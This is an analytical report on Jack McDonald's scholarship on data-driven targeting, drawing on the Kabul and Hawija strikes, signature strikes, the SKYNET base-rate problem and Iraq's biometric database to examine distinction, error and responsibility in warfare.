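# Jack McDonald on algorithmic warfare and data-driven targeting

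## Who Jack McDonald is and how a target is chosen

Jack McDonald is a senior lecturer in war studies at King's College London who writes about how armed forces use law, data and technology to decide whom they may kill. Data-driven targeting means choosing people or places to attack from stored or intercepted information, such as phone signals, drone video, biometric records or messages from informants. Algorithmic warfare is a looser term for operations in which software does part of that work, by sorting the information, estimating the damage a bomb will do or proposing targets.

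McDonald has published three books. *Ethics, Law and Justifying Targeted Killings* (2016) examined how the Obama administration defended its drone strikes. *Enemies Known and Unknown* (2017) dealt with law, technology and strategy in the American conflict with al-Qaeda. In *What is War For?* (2023), he argued that nobody can explain the changing character of war without its material and social setting. According to his King's College London staff profile, *Dr Jack McDonald*, he works in particular on "identification problems in war and national security", or roughly, how a force knows who or what it is about to attack. His shorter pieces include chapters on distinction in electronic attacks (2017), command responsibility for autonomous agents (2019) and digital informants (2025). *Information Privacy and Just War Theory* (2020) weighed the harm of collecting data about a population against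 the injustice of killing noncombatants on poor information. He has also directed the university's Centre for Science and Security Studies. In mid-2026 he was still working on a book about data ethics in armed conflict.

Most of this work is about distinction, the duty in the law of war to direct attacks only at combatants and military objects. NATO's targeting doctrine, *AJP-3.9* (2016), combines that duty with a second one, to take all feasible precautions against incidental harm to civilians. The United States declined to subscribe to that paragraph because it disagreed about the origin of the second duty. American lawyers derive it from proportionality, which permits an attack on a military target that may foreseeably kill civilians, provided the expected harm is not excessive in relation to the expected military advantage.

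A person is liable to attack when they have lost, through status or conduct, the protection that would make attacking them wrong or unlawful. A soldier is liable by status, even when asleep in barracks. A civilian becomes liable by conduct, for example while driving a car bomb towards a checkpoint. Uniforms and insignia usually make status visible. Conduct is harder to identify, because someone has to infer what a person is doing from the available information, and the inference can be wrong even when all the information is correct.

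### The Kabul strike, step by step

A targeting chain is the sequence of steps, shared among many people and systems, from collecting information to striking a target and assessing the result. For targets that appear at short notice, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 3-60* (2018) divides the American version into find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021 is an unusually clear example because the US military published an almost minute-by-minute account of it after admitting that it had killed the wrong people.

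Collection began with a real threat. Three days earlier ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of Islamic State, had attacked the airport where American forces were running their evacuation, killing 13 service members and well over a hundred civilians. General Kenneth McKenzie of U.S. Central Command (2021) told reporters that in the 36 hours before the strike, his officers received more than 60 pieces of intelligence about further attacks. Such reports came mostly from signals and partly from human sources. Some matched the drone footage, while others conflicted with it. They pointed to a compound that ISIS-K planners were using and, repeatedly, to a white Toyota Corolla. The command sent as many as six Reaper drones to watch the compound.

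At 8:52 in the morning a white Corolla driven by Zemari Ahmadi, an aid worker, pulled up there. Two men got out and took a bag from a third, and the drones followed the car for the next eight hours. It picked up another man with a bag. The men then unloaded bags and jugs at a different compound, which housed the office of an aid group, Nutrition and Education International. At about that moment a report arrived that an ISIS-K cell leader was dropping off supplies somewhere in Kabul. In the afternoon several men loaded the boot with a package that analysts judged to be explosives "based on the careful handling and size of the material", in the words of the military's investigation, quoted in Fox News' *Afghan family continue to mourn lives lost in botched US drone strike*.

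McKenzie maintained afterwards that the intelligence about the first compound had been good, and that rockets were fired from it at the airport less than a day later. The mistake was to draw a conclusion about a man from a sound report about a place where he had stopped. The command picked the car by its movements, and nobody had chosen Ahmadi by name. This brings the case close to a signature strike, an attack on unnamed people whose behaviour fits a pattern that analysts take as a sign of fighters. Once the analysts had the pattern in mind, they found more to fit into it during eight more hours of video. They also lacked a good comparison, because they did not have the resources to follow anyone else as closely.

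Legal and civilian-harm review comes next, and it can be slow for a planned strike. The Department of Defense has a procedure for compiling, verifying and circulating a no-strike list of protected sites, and a method for estimating collateral damage. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, recalled in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* that planners told him in 2015 that approving a target in Syria could take more than 45 days. In Kabul the cell acted under self-defence rules and needed only "reasonable certainty" that the car was an imminent threat. McKenzie stressed that the strike was not rushed, but he also explained that his people had no time to establish a "pattern of life", meaning a target's habits over a longer period.

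As precautions, the cell waited until the car was stationary and set the missile's fuse so that the warhead would explode inside the vehicle. It counted two adult men at the scene. According to CBS News, the Air Force's inspector general found that video from two minutes before the launch showed a child in the compound, but nobody noticed the child in real time.

Software companies now offer help at this point in the chain. The data firm Palantir has demonstrated a tool that draws on several sources to check whether civilians are in or beside a building that planners propose to hit. Such a tool might have detected the child, but it is much less clear that it could have corrected the belief that Ahmadi's cargo was a bomb. A lawyer reviewing the strike would have relied on the same belief. *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL*, an article on international humanitarian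 law, describes a general weakness of this kind, in which commanders and lawyers rely heavily on intelligence assessments when they judge an attack lawful and adopt the analysts' biases as well.

The commander of the strike cell approved the strike. Coffee or Die's *‘Evidence of a Child’ Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike* places the commander in Kabul, while Janes' *USAF inspector general recommends airstrike procedure changes* places the cell itself in Qatar. At 4:51 p.m. the Corolla backed into a compound about three kilometres from the airport, the closest it had come all day. A single Hellfire missile hit the car at 4:53.

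The cell then repeated the error when it assessed the strike. It saw a fireball larger than a Hellfire should produce and reported a secondary explosion, which seemed to confirm that the car had carried explosives. Analysts later concluded that the most likely cause was a propane tank behind the car, although they could not rule out a small quantity of explosive. Central Command acknowledged within about six hours that civilians might have died, but senior officers kept defending the strike until 17 September, when McKenzie called it a mistake.

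The strike had killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The Secretary of Defense ordered a separate inquiry by the inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, who interviewed 29 people, 22 of them directly involved. Said found that the car had posed no risk to American forces and that execution errors, confirmation bias and communication breakdowns had led to the deaths, according to the Department of Defense's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021). He found no violation of the law of war and no criminal negligence by any individual. He told reporters that he had found "an aggregate process breakdown, in which many people are involved", as quoted in Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021). Hina Shamsi, a lawyer for the victims' families, concluded more harshly from the military's documents that the personnel had seen what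 they wanted to see. McKenzie had already declared himself fully responsible.

### Remote warfare as a family of problems

McDonald had addressed such arrangements in a 2021 article on remote warfare and the legitimacy of military capabilities. Scholars use "remote warfare" to mean intervening in distant conflicts through drones, special forces, contractors or the training of partner armies, without large numbers of one's own ground troops. McDonald argues that this should not be treated as a type of war. Air strikes and special forces are ordinary parts of a modern military, so the label does not separate remote war from any other kind. It also covers activities as different as training missions and cyberattacks, and critics object to them for different reasons. They object to drones because the operator runs no risk, and to special forces because governments keep them secret. Remote warfare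 is also not obviously new, since European empires used aircraft to control restive populations between the world wars.

McDonald thinks the cases share a group of worries about legitimacy, meaning whether other states and a country's own public accept its conduct as rightful. The worries concern capabilities, which he understands as whole systems of equipment, people, bases and agreements between partners. He borrows Ludwig Wittgenstein's idea of family resemblance, in which the members of a group have overlapping features without all sharing any single one.

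He sorts the worries into four problems. First, states can shape a war without openly breaking international norms, as the United States and its allies did by backing the Syrian Democratic Forces against Islamic State instead of sending a conventional army. Second, governments can get round constraints at home. In August 2013 the House of Commons voted against bombing Syria, but British drones later flew there anyway, collecting intelligence for coalition partners who could strike. Third, a state can control its exposure to a distant conflict by leaving much of the danger to local partners and agreeing procedures with rival powers to keep incidents from escalating.

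The fourth, responsibility, is the most directly relevant to targeting. Operators, and even states, can hand control of an armed drone to one another in mid-flight, and outsiders cannot observe some of the essential work, such as data processing. McDonald argues that states keep their responsibility and "seek to create an image of non-responsibility". He disagrees with scholars who describe states as handing the burden of war over to proxies or machines.

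He does think political leaders can now direct distant operations more closely than before. Senior officers in the Pentagon could watch live battlefield video by the mid-1990s, and in 2011 Barack Obama followed the raid that killed Osama bin Laden as it happened. Obama also regularly authorised strikes that earlier presidents would have had to leave to commanders in the field. Yet the communications that allow Washington to make these decisions run through other countries. The United States has used Ramstein air base in Germany since 1953, and such shared bases were originally meant to defend Europe against the Soviet Union. After advances in communications in the 1990s, data links at Ramstein could carry the commands that release a drone's weapons. McDonald suggests that the base was neither necessary nor sufficient for the American campaigns, since Washington would probably have found another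 route. Even so, Germany's consent to a base for defending Europe had drawn it into drone strikes.

Relatives of people killed in Yemen sued the German government and won a ruling in 2019 that it must assess whether the American strikes complied with international law. The court imposed no punishment, and McDonald cites the case as evidence that a state can be closely involved in a strike and still avoid formal responsibility. The Federal Administrative Court overturned the judgment in 2020, and the Federal Constitutional Court rejected the claimants' complaint in 2025.

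His other example, the "red card", seems at first to work the opposite way, by giving each partner a veto. *Optimizing Coalition Air Warfare* (Jacobsen and Saugmann, 2019) describes how a central American headquarters assigns targets to the aircraft of different nations, and how a national team, led by the red card holder, must approve each target before its country's aircraft attack. According to Utrecht University, the holder has legal and intelligence experts at hand and checks a proposed strike against the national mandate and the law, including distinction and proportionality.

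The Dutch strike on Hawija, in Iraq, shows how much such a veto depends on information. On the night of 2 June 2015 two Dutch F-16s bombed an Islamic State car-bomb factory, a target in preparation since December. The explosives inside set off a second blast that reached far beyond the site and killed at least 70 civilians. The Intercept (2022) reported that the damage estimate had flagged a single shed, and quoted the American chief of targets: "Secondary effects are impossible to estimate with any level of accuracy." The planners knew that the factory held explosives but not the quantity, and they could not learn it from a model of what the bombs themselves would do to nearby buildings.

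The Dutch red card holder had asked to move the attack from nine in the evening to just before midnight, when fewer people would be on the streets. An official commission of inquiry judged this a careful decision. But the Dutch relied entirely on American intelligence, as the Dutch cabinet concedes in its *Kabinetsreactie rapport commissie Sorgdrager* (2025), and joined the process so late that they could judge only whether the others had followed the right procedures. Just Security's *The Netherlands Apologizes for Involvement in Hawija Airstrike* (2025) adds that the red card holder had no Dutch military lawyer to consult. An ally could still refuse a strike, and at least one other had refused this one based on the available intelligence, according to Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm and for which McDonald has produced research. Airwars also obtained documents showing that the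 Dutch holder knew the damage might exceed the estimate.

The check can also fail when its information is out of date. In another coalition strike that the Dutch later investigated, the damage estimate was seven weeks old, and the Islamic State members who had lived in the building had apparently left. Just Security reported that two families were moving out when the bomb fell and that nobody inside survived.

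After Hawija, the Dutch detachment commander ticked "no" for suspected civilian harm on the reporting form because he had seen no hard evidence. Journalists established which country had dropped the bombs only four years later. The cabinet apologised in March 2025 but maintained that the attack had been lawful. Later that month, the defence minister announced that video of the aftermath, supposedly overwritten the day after the strike, had been found at a military base. The commission reopened its inquiry and delivered an addendum in January 2026 (Dutch Ministry of Defence, 2026). McDonald's scheme explains the long silence well, since outsiders cannot tell whose decision a coalition strike was. It explains less about why the intelligence services missed the quantity of explosives, because a state acting alone could have had the same gap in its knowledge.

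## American drone strikes on people identified by their behaviour

In its campaign against al-Qaeda in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia, the United States often had to work out who the people under its drones were. This was a more basic problem than the coalition's at Hawija, where it knew what it was attacking but misjudged the effects. McDonald examined the American campaign in *Enemies Known and Unknown* (2017), written during Barack Obama's second term. Obama ordered at least 563 strikes outside traditional battlefields, about ten times as many as George W. Bush, according to E-International Relations' *Death by Data*.

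A personality strike targets a named person whose identity the attacker has established. Signature strikes, which the Kabul case resembled, select targets by their behaviour. Micah Zenko's *Targeted Killings and Signature Strikes*, a 2012 article for the Council on Foreign Relations, traces the practice to early 2008. Until then, American operators in Pakistan had to confirm a suspected militant leader's identity before striking. Under the new rule, they could hit a convoy that looked like those of al-Qaeda or Taliban leaders on the run, provided they judged the risk to civilians low. That summer Bush loosened the rule again, to what one of his officials called "a sort of 'reasonable man' standard".

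When the CIA's deputy director told Obama that the agency did not necessarily know who these men were, Obama answered, "That's not good enough for me." He still let the strikes in Pakistan continue, and in April 2012 he authorised them in Yemen. The exact criteria stayed secret. One official told the New York Times of a joke that when the CIA sees "three guys doing jumping jacks", it suspects a terrorist training camp. Many signatures were probably less visible than that. Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, said in 2014 that the United States kills people on the basis of metadata, which covers who called whom, when and from where, but not what they said. A drone operator said his unit often located a SIM card and assumed that the person holding the phone was the intended target.

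Zenko also counts the first American targeted killing in Yemen, in November 2002, as a signature strike. This stretches the term, because an analyst had recognised the voice of the target, Abu Ali al-Harithi, on a satellite phone call from the car that was hit. The label better fits the five people who died with Harithi, since the CIA was not sure who they were. One of them was an American citizen.

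As of mid-2012, no official had defended signature strikes on the record, although the press had been reporting them for four years. Jeh Johnson, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, defended lethal force against "known, individual members of the enemy". When asked about signature strikes, John Brennan, Obama's counterterrorism adviser, replied that he had been speaking about strikes on particular individuals. The CIA renamed the practice "terrorist attack disruption strikes", and several agencies objected when the journalist Daniel Klaidman published the new name. Officials were silent partly because the government could not lawfully describe how the CIA carried out covert action. Obama signalled in 2013 that he would phase out signature strikes, and the Trump administration reportedly revived them in 2017.

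### The strike in Khashamir

On 29 August 2012 an American drone strike in the village of Khashamir killed the brother-in-law and nephew of Faisal bin Ali Jaber, a Yemeni engineer who was there for his eldest son's wedding. The brother-in-law, Salem, was an imam who had preached against al-Qaeda the previous Friday. Soon afterwards three young strangers arrived and demanded to see him. Salem feared that they belonged to al-Qaeda, so he took along the nephew, Waleed, who was one of the village's two policemen. They met the strangers in the open outside the mosque, where Salem thought he and Waleed would be safest. Within minutes the drone killed all five.

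E-International Relations describes this as "likely" a signature strike, but the American government has never told the family how it chose the target, so the claim that a behaviour pattern led to the attack is an allegation. The public facts fit two accounts. Officials may have known who the three visitors were and carried out a personality strike that also killed two bystanders, or they may have seen only a suspicious gathering, in which case Salem and Waleed may have become part of the pattern by attending it.

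Jaber's main questions apply in either case: why did Yemeni forces not detain the strangers, and why did the drone not fire while they were alone? The strangers must have passed a checkpoint less than a kilometre from the village, and there was a military base three kilometres away. In 2014 a Yemeni security official gave one of Jaber's relatives a bag holding $100,000 in sequentially marked notes, which he said came from the United States, but the security service refused to confirm this in writing. Jaber sued in Washington for an apology and a declaration that the strike was unlawful, and asked for no money. In 2017 an appeals court held that the case raised a political question it could not rule on, although one of the judges, Janice Rogers Brown, called congressional oversight of the drone programme a "joke". Jaber was also a claimant in the German case about Ramstein.

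### How war came to target individuals

McDonald begins his explanation of such strikes with law and organisation. Guerrillas and terrorists hide among civilians because they would quickly lose if the state could pick them out. A state that ignores the law can respond by attacking the population around them. The Argentine general Luciano Benjamín Menéndez, for example, expected to kill 25,000 "subversives" and 20,000 sympathisers, and to make 5,000 mistakes. But a state that accepts its legal duty to distinguish fighters from civilians has to find the group's members one at a time. McDonald calls the result "individuated warfare", which he thinks arises when a rule-abiding state becomes very good at targeting and thinks of war as killing particular people instead of fighting battles.

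McDonald's model case is the hunt for al-Qaeda in Iraq by American special forces under General Stanley McChrystal. Military targeting normally ran in cycles of 24 to 72 hours, which was too slow against people who kept moving. McChrystal's command added two steps, exploit and analyse, to the usual sequence of find, fix and finish. Soldiers who found a mobile phone in a raid could send its number to the National Security Agency (NSA), which had records of every mobile call in Iraq since the networks came back on. The call history pointed to other possible members, and so to the next raid. McDonald compares this to snowball sampling, in which a social scientist asks each participant to suggest others. The CIA had tried something similar in Vietnam with card files, but clerks had to fetch and cross-reference the cards by hand.

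The method is much less effective without soldiers on the ground, because a raid can yield phones, papers and prisoners, while a missile destroys much of what it hits. In Yemen and the tribal areas of Pakistan, the United States also had few informants and depended heavily on intercepted signals. According to a leaked military document from 2013, foreign governments with their own agendas often supplied these intercepts. McDonald describes the campaign as a product of careful identification, but part of it took place in countries where identification was hardest.

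Some critics deny that these strikes are war. The French philosopher Grégoire Chamayou argues that a fight in which only one side can die has degenerated into hunting. McDonald replies that the rules of war regulate killing and have never required a fair fight. Generals have always wanted one-sided victories, and artillery crews have long killed people they could not see. This is a good answer to the complaint about fairness, but it doesn't answer the separate objection, from lawyers such as Philip Alston, that scattered strikes may not amount to an armed conflict. McDonald mostly takes the American legal position on that question as given, because his subject is what follows from it.

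### What an attacker must know about a person

People usually say that someone "is" a civilian or "is" a combatant, which McDonald thinks hides the work of finding out which they are. In 1943 American pilots shot down the plane of Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, a uniformed officer of an enemy navy, and his membership of that navy was enough to make him a lawful target. Harithi wore no uniform, and the Americans could connect him to al-Qaeda only through facts about him as an individual. The legal scholars Samuel Issacharoff and Richard Pildes took the growing need for such facts as a sign that the standard for legitimate killing was changing, but McDonald attributes that need to the type of enemy.

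How much an attacker must know also depends on how the law defines membership of an armed group, on which the United States and the International Committee of the Red Cross disagree. In its 2009 guidance, the Red Cross counted people as members only if they had a "continuous combat function", meaning a lasting role that involves taking a direct part in hostilities. Anyone else loses protection from attack only while committing a hostile act. Such an act must be likely to cause military harm, death, injury or destruction, must cause that harm directly, and must be meant to help one side against another.

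The Pentagon's Law of War manual, in the version McDonald discussed, accepted much more as evidence of membership. An oath of loyalty could count, but so could using a group's secret routes, entering its private facilities or travelling with its members. Critics of the Red Cross, among them the military lawyer Kenneth Watkin, objected that its test protects people who buy parts for roadside bombs and build them. Michael Schmitt thought it absurd that a farmer who fights every night should regain protection every morning. Nils Melzer defended the guidance, arguing that counting every supporter as a member would erase the line between direct and indirect participation in hostilities.

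McDonald examines how the choice of definition affects intelligence work, without saying who is right. Under the narrower definition an analyst has to look for signs of fighting, while the wider one also treats journeys, phone calls and acquaintances as evidence, which makes an agency that can collect them in bulk far more useful. Salem's conversation with al-Qaeda members outside a mosque at Khashamir would be almost no evidence of his status by the Red Cross test. By the American criteria, being with them could have counted towards membership, even though he may have gone there to argue with them.

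A 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, which the United States has not joined, requires attackers to presume that a person is a civilian when in doubt. The Pentagon did not accept this presumption when McDonald wrote. It revised its Law of War Manual in 2023 and now tells commanders to presume that people are protected unless the available information indicates that they are lawful targets.

McDonald finds signature strikes less anomalous than they look, a conclusion many critics of drones would resist. Most people who have died in war were strangers to those who killed them, and a column of tanks is also a pattern of behaviour. A name is only one way of connecting a person to a hostile group. If the pattern satisfies the rules of engagement, a signature strike is in his view "no different from any other use of lethal force". The difficulty is that analysts must first build a picture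 of how members of the group behave, and then separately judge whether a particular person fits it. A mistake in the picture affects their judgement of everyone they compare with it.

Even when officials know a person's name, they must still infer whether that person is a lawful target. Officials and lawyers took a median of 35.5 days to approve a person as a target, and their review could prevent attacks. Johnson, for example, refused to approve attacks on the Somali group al-Shabaab, apart from senior figures who also belonged to al-Qaeda. But the government knew who Anwar al-Awlaki, an American citizen and well-known preacher, was when it killed him in Yemen in 2011. The dispute was about whether secret intelligence had correctly shown him to be a lawful target, and whether the president had the authority to decide.

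### Why a good test can flag mostly the wrong people

McDonald calls judgements from large collections of data "probabilistic and prone to error", but he does not calculate how large the error might be. The figures in the following example are invented for this report. Suppose a region has 1,000,000 adults, and a computer test flags 90% of the fighters among them and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else.

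| | If 30,000 are fighters | If 3,000 are fighters |
|---|---|---|
| Fighters flagged | 27,000 | 2,700 |
| Others flagged | 48,500 | 49,850 |
| Total flagged | 75,500 | 52,550 |
| Share of flagged people who are fighters | about 36% | about 5% |

The test is equally accurate in both columns, but its results are worse in the second because fighters are rarer there, so the small error rate applies to an even larger majority of innocent people. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem, and it matters for terrorism because terrorists are rare almost everywhere.

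Analysts can identify fighters more accurately with more evidence. If a second test is just as accurate and its errors are independent of the first test's, the share of fighters among people flagged by both rises to about 91% in the first case and 49% in the second. Independence is hard to achieve because two analysts who study the same phone records, or who have both heard that a white Corolla is suspicious, are likely to make the same mistake.

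Files leaked by Edward Snowden partly document one real case, an NSA program called SKYNET that searched Pakistani phone data for the habits of terrorist couriers, such as certain travel patterns or frequent changes of handset. It gave its highest score to Ahmed Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Pakistan, who met militants to interview them. The data scientist Patrick Ball calculated that even a false-positive rate of 0.008 per cent would misclassify about 15,000 people across Pakistan's population. He also pointed out that the NSA had very few known terrorists from which to build the model. If the agency tested the model on the same people, the results would greatly overstate its accuracy.

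Nobody outside the government knows whether SKYNET ever led to a strike. A flag may do no more than start an investigation, so these error rates don't measure the share of innocent people among those killed. They do indicate how many wrongly flagged people the later checks have to catch.

### Accuracy, and who judges it

Estimating the real share raises the problem that opens McDonald's book. He noticed that people were using the same data to argue both that targeted killings were precise, useful and legal and that they were excessive, useless and illegal. The data could support either conclusion, depending on how people defined the terms, so he asked who was defining them.

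Figures for Pakistan support McDonald's argument. Lucy Suchman, in *Algorithmic Warfare and the Reinvention of Accuracy*, cites the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's data on 3,341 people killed by American strikes there between 2004 and 2015. The data classify 190 as children, 534 as civilians, 52 as high-profile targets and the remaining 2,565, more than three quarters, as "other". Civilians and children made up about 22% of the dead if everyone in the "other" category was a fighter, and 98% if everyone in it was a civilian. Neither is a sensible estimate, but the gap shows how much the civilian share depends on the rule for classifying unidentified people.

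The Obama administration reportedly counted all men of military age in a strike zone as combatants unless intelligence proved after their deaths that they were innocent. In figures published in 2016, it estimated that between 64 and 117 non-combatants had been killed outside the main war zones, while independent estimates ran from 207 to 801. It gave no dates or places, so outsiders could not check which deaths accounted for the difference. McDonald doubts that better counting would settle the wider argument, because governments and human rights groups disagree about how much harm to civilians is acceptable.

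Suchman, a scholar of science and technology, goes further and argues that the claims of accuracy confuse hitting the chosen point with hitting a legitimate target. Brennan confused the two when he suggested that no earlier weapon had allowed the United States to distinguish more effectively between a terrorist and innocent civilians. A drone's camera and missile may help an operator avoid hitting neighbouring houses, but they cannot show whether the person targeted belongs to al-Qaeda.

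Suchman extends the argument to Project Maven, a Pentagon programme begun in 2017 to label objects in drone video automatically. People had to label some 150,000 images by hand, using 38 categories, before the software could learn from them. Suchman asks what makes a vehicle an "ISIS pickup truck". If the people who made the labels relied on stereotypes, the software will repeat those stereotypes faster. She also quotes Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, as saying that terrorism is hard for machine learning because it is so rare.

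McDonald and Suchman both regard "combatant" as a category that people apply, and both think the important decisions come before anyone fires. They disagree about the law and about what technology can do. McDonald thinks legal rules do shape American targeting, and that large-scale data analysis is fundamentally an attempt to tell lawful targets from unlawful ones. Suchman describes the strikes as extrajudicial assassinations that depend on ethnic and behavioural profiling, and she believes more automation can only make them worse.

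Her distinction between hitting and identifying is convincing, and it is a serious problem for Brennan's claim. The prediction about automation is harder to accept in so general a form, because better image analysis might reduce some errors, such as failing to notice a child on a video feed. The Pakistan figures also show only that most of the dead were unidentified, not that they were civilians. McDonald's view has a weakness too. He infers that the targeting process is careful largely from official statements, leaks and published procedures, while the intelligence behind individual strikes remains secret. A long legal review is evidence that officials took care, but they could still have been wrong.

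McDonald also identifies a harm that would remain even if every identification were correct. Civilians can often see a battle coming and flee. When a war follows particular people, the battlefield in effect moves with them, and their neighbours do not know who is on the list. Abdulrahman al-Awlaki, the preacher's sixteen-year-old son, died in Yemen in October 2011 when a strike reportedly meant for an al-Qaeda member hit a group of friends having a barbecue. He had no way of knowing that he was in danger. Salem had thought about his safety, but he chose an open place to protect himself against al-Qaeda.

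McDonald does not equate this loss of control with death or injury, and he accepts that it breaks no rule. Armies have to give warnings only when circumstances permit, and not if an attack depends on surprise. Israel has sometimes dropped a small charge on a roof to make residents leave before it destroys the building, but one family in Gaza in 2014 did not understand what the first explosion meant until a neighbour told them to flee. The technique is of little use when the target is a person, who would also hear the warning and leave.

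## Iraq's biometric database and responsibility for data-based killing

In Iraq, American soldiers on the ground could record residents' fingerprints, irises and faces, which a drone over Yemen could not do. Insurgents wore no uniforms or name tags, as Goch noted in *Biometrics technology reveals true identities* (2008), so the army set out to learn more about the population they were hiding in. Patrols that had once taken a census of Baghdad's neighbourhoods began to carry scanners. By May 2008 a classified army database covered more than 2.2 million people, including many Iraqis and some Afghans, according to Kingsbury's *The U.S. Army Ramps Up Biometrics to ID Baghdad Residents* (2008). It included people who had been detained as well as people who had only accepted a small business grant.

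Few of the Iraqis in the database had much choice about being included. Houssam Azzam was 17 when American troops detained him in a round-up of young men in Fallujah in 2004, although he says he had only joined peaceful protests. A year later, Salam Khalid had to give his biometric data to enter Fallujah, his home city. The Financial Express' *Why does the US still retain the biometrics of millions of Iraqis?* reports both cases and quotes a contractor who registered everyone from cleaners to senior officials, often for 12 hours a day. Matthews reported in *Double-Edged Sword* (2009) that the records covered more than 2.5 million Iraqis by August 2009, which was roughly one in twelve.

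Fingerprints provide different information from the phone patterns that the NSA studied in Pakistan. The World's *CSI Iraq* (2013) describes how investigators could lift a print from a roadside bomb and look for it in the database. A match is good evidence that a particular man touched an object, but not that he knew what it was for, since a shopkeeper might have handled the tape used in the bomb. Biometrics could therefore identify someone without establishing whether he was liable to attack. The records also had faults. Annie Jacobsen, who wrote a book about the programme, said that troops and contractors had assembled them "on the fly, with almost no oversight", and that much of the data could be incomplete or wrong.

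### The army's fear of a "hit list"

The danger to people in the database was obvious early on. In June 2006 Sunni gunmen took students off a bus, separated them by sect and murdered 21 Shiites. The next month Shiite militiamen set up a fake checkpoint and killed up to 50 Sunnis after reading their identity documents. Many Iraqis carried false papers for this reason, according to *Iraqi Biometric Identification System*, a page by the American privacy group EPIC. They could not falsify their irises in the same way, and the Pentagon's published specifications allowed a biometric file to include religious affiliation. In July 2007 EPIC, Human Rights Watch and Privacy International warned the Secretary of Defense, Robert Gates, that the system could lead to reprisals and killings.

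Within three weeks an American officer, Lieutenant Colonel John Velliquette, had said much the same, telling a group of bloggers that the data could become "a hit list if it gets in the wrong hands". He was probably talking about a smaller database than the army's main one. The United States had begun building a separate database for the Iraqi government in 2004, and Velliquette said "the Iraqi system" held about 750,000 records. SourceWatch's *Bloggers' Roundtable chart 2 (August-October 2007)* lists him as the Iraqi biometrics manager in a coalition programme to assist the police.

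As the Americans prepared to leave, some Iraqis feared that transferring the biometric database to the Iraqi government would expose people who had worked with the US military or help to settle sectarian scores, WUSF (2010) reported. American soldiers had also scanned the irises of men joining the Sahwa, the mostly Sunni groups that turned against al-Qaeda. The prime minister, Nouri al-Maliki, reportedly promised to take such fighters into his forces, but after the withdrawal his government jailed Sunni men instead. Responsible Statecraft (2021) recalled this history amid reports that the United States had lost control of its portable scanners in Afghanistan. The Iraqis' fear was reasonable even if the biometric files played no part in Maliki's arrests.

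The United States kept its own copy, and in 2023 the records of nearly 3 million Iraqis were still in a West Virginia database that the Pentagon built to share information with immigration and law enforcement agencies. A 2005 policy provided for storing such data "indefinitely in support of the War on Terrorism". When Azzam passed through Baghdad airport in 2022, the photograph the Americans had taken of him at 17 appeared on the customs officer's screen. Khalid wants the United States either to give the data to Iraq or to destroy it, though only destroying it would remove the risk that Velliquette described.

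### Where a fighter's knowledge comes from

In his 2020 article, McDonald uses the Iraqi database to expose a gap in just war theory, the branch of moral philosophy concerned with when people may go to war and how they may fight. Its debates often rely on invented cases in which everyone knows the facts. Philosophers ask how certain a soldier must be before firing, but seldom how the soldier got the information.

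McDonald's argument starts from a duty to investigate before attacking. In an example he takes from the philosopher Holly Smith, a military leader's lieutenants recommend bombing a compound that might house enemy soldiers. Before giving the order, the leader must find out whether the soldiers are there, and whether civilians are too. No leader can do this alone. In pitched battles, leaders could largely tell soldiers from civilians by their uniforms. When the enemy hides among civilians, the leader depends on an organisation that intercepts calls, watches houses and compares records, mostly of people who are not fighters.

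Collecting those records can be a privacy harm, which is harm done to people or a society by collecting, processing or spreading information about them. McDonald takes this idea from the legal scholar Daniel Solove, who also includes interference in a person's life. The harm can exist even if no individual notices a loss, for instance when a whole population lives under surveillance. McDonald concludes that a morally permissible attack is likely to depend on earlier harmful acts, and that a theory of just war has to take those acts into account.

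The conclusion is modest and, within its limits, persuasive. Azzam's detention and scanning affected him whether or not anybody later used his file. It is less clear that using wrongly obtained data makes the later attack worse. If soldiers correctly identify a bomb-maker from a fingerprint they took by coercion, the coercion wronged somebody, but the bomb-maker is no less dangerous. Some criminal courts exclude improperly obtained evidence even when it is true, partly to discourage the police from obtaining more. The law of war has no such rule for intelligence and, as McDonald notes, contains little about privacy.

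### The trade-off between privacy and mistaken killing

Outside war, people who care about privacy usually want an organisation to collect only the data it needs for a given purpose. McDonald calls this preference "minimal" and the preference in war "maximal". An attacker has a duty to work out an attack's likely effects and to reduce uncertainty as far as possible beforehand, so there never seems to be a good reason to turn down more information.

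Once privacy counts as well, the two preferences conflict. An army that collects less data may mistake more civilians for fighters or lose more of its own soldiers. McDonald calls this a "privacy/targeting trade-off". He points out that killing an innocent person is so much worse than scanning one that the comparison could justify stripping an entire population of its privacy. He expects even a traditional account of just war to permit a great deal of this.

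The available figures are too crude to show whether the trade-off was a good one in Iraq. *DOD Biometrics and Forensics* (2017), a review by Congress's auditors, the GAO, found that the military had used biometrics and forensics to capture or kill 1,700 people since 2008, and to keep 92,000 others off its bases. These totals are not limited to Iraq. Even if all 1,700 had been Iraqis, the army would have held files on more than 1,700 people for each one it captured or killed. But files can also be used to clear people, so the trade-off depends on how many innocent people the records saved from arrest or death, a number the auditors' totals do not include.

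The trade-off also exists only if more data reduces mistakes, which it does not always do. The strike cell in Kabul had plenty of reports and video, and it still mistook an aid worker for a bomber. A million hastily entered files can produce false matches as well as true ones. Where collecting more data does not improve identification, an army does not have to choose between privacy and accuracy, and accuracy cannot justify the maximal preference.

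### Whether revisionist theories can explain the harm

McDonald thinks privacy creates more trouble for one side of a long-running debate in just war theory than for the other. Traditionalists, such as Michael Walzer, the best known, judge whether a war is just separately from how people fight it. They hold that soldiers on both sides have an equal right to kill one another, whoever started the war, and that neither side may deliberately attack civilians. On this view, soldiers lose their protection from attack because they are dangerous, even if they are guilty of nothing.

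Revisionists deny that soldiers on the two sides are moral equals. In *The Ethics of Killing in War*, McMahan (2004) uses one of Walzer's own examples to argue against him. A bank robber who shoots a guard reaching for a gun cannot plead self-defence, because he had no right to rob the bank. McMahan argues that soldiers who attack for an unjust cause are in much the same position. Ignorance or coercion may excuse them for killing, but it does not make the killing permissible. For McMahan, people are liable to attack because they are morally responsible for an unjust threat or for a wrong that gives the other side a just cause.

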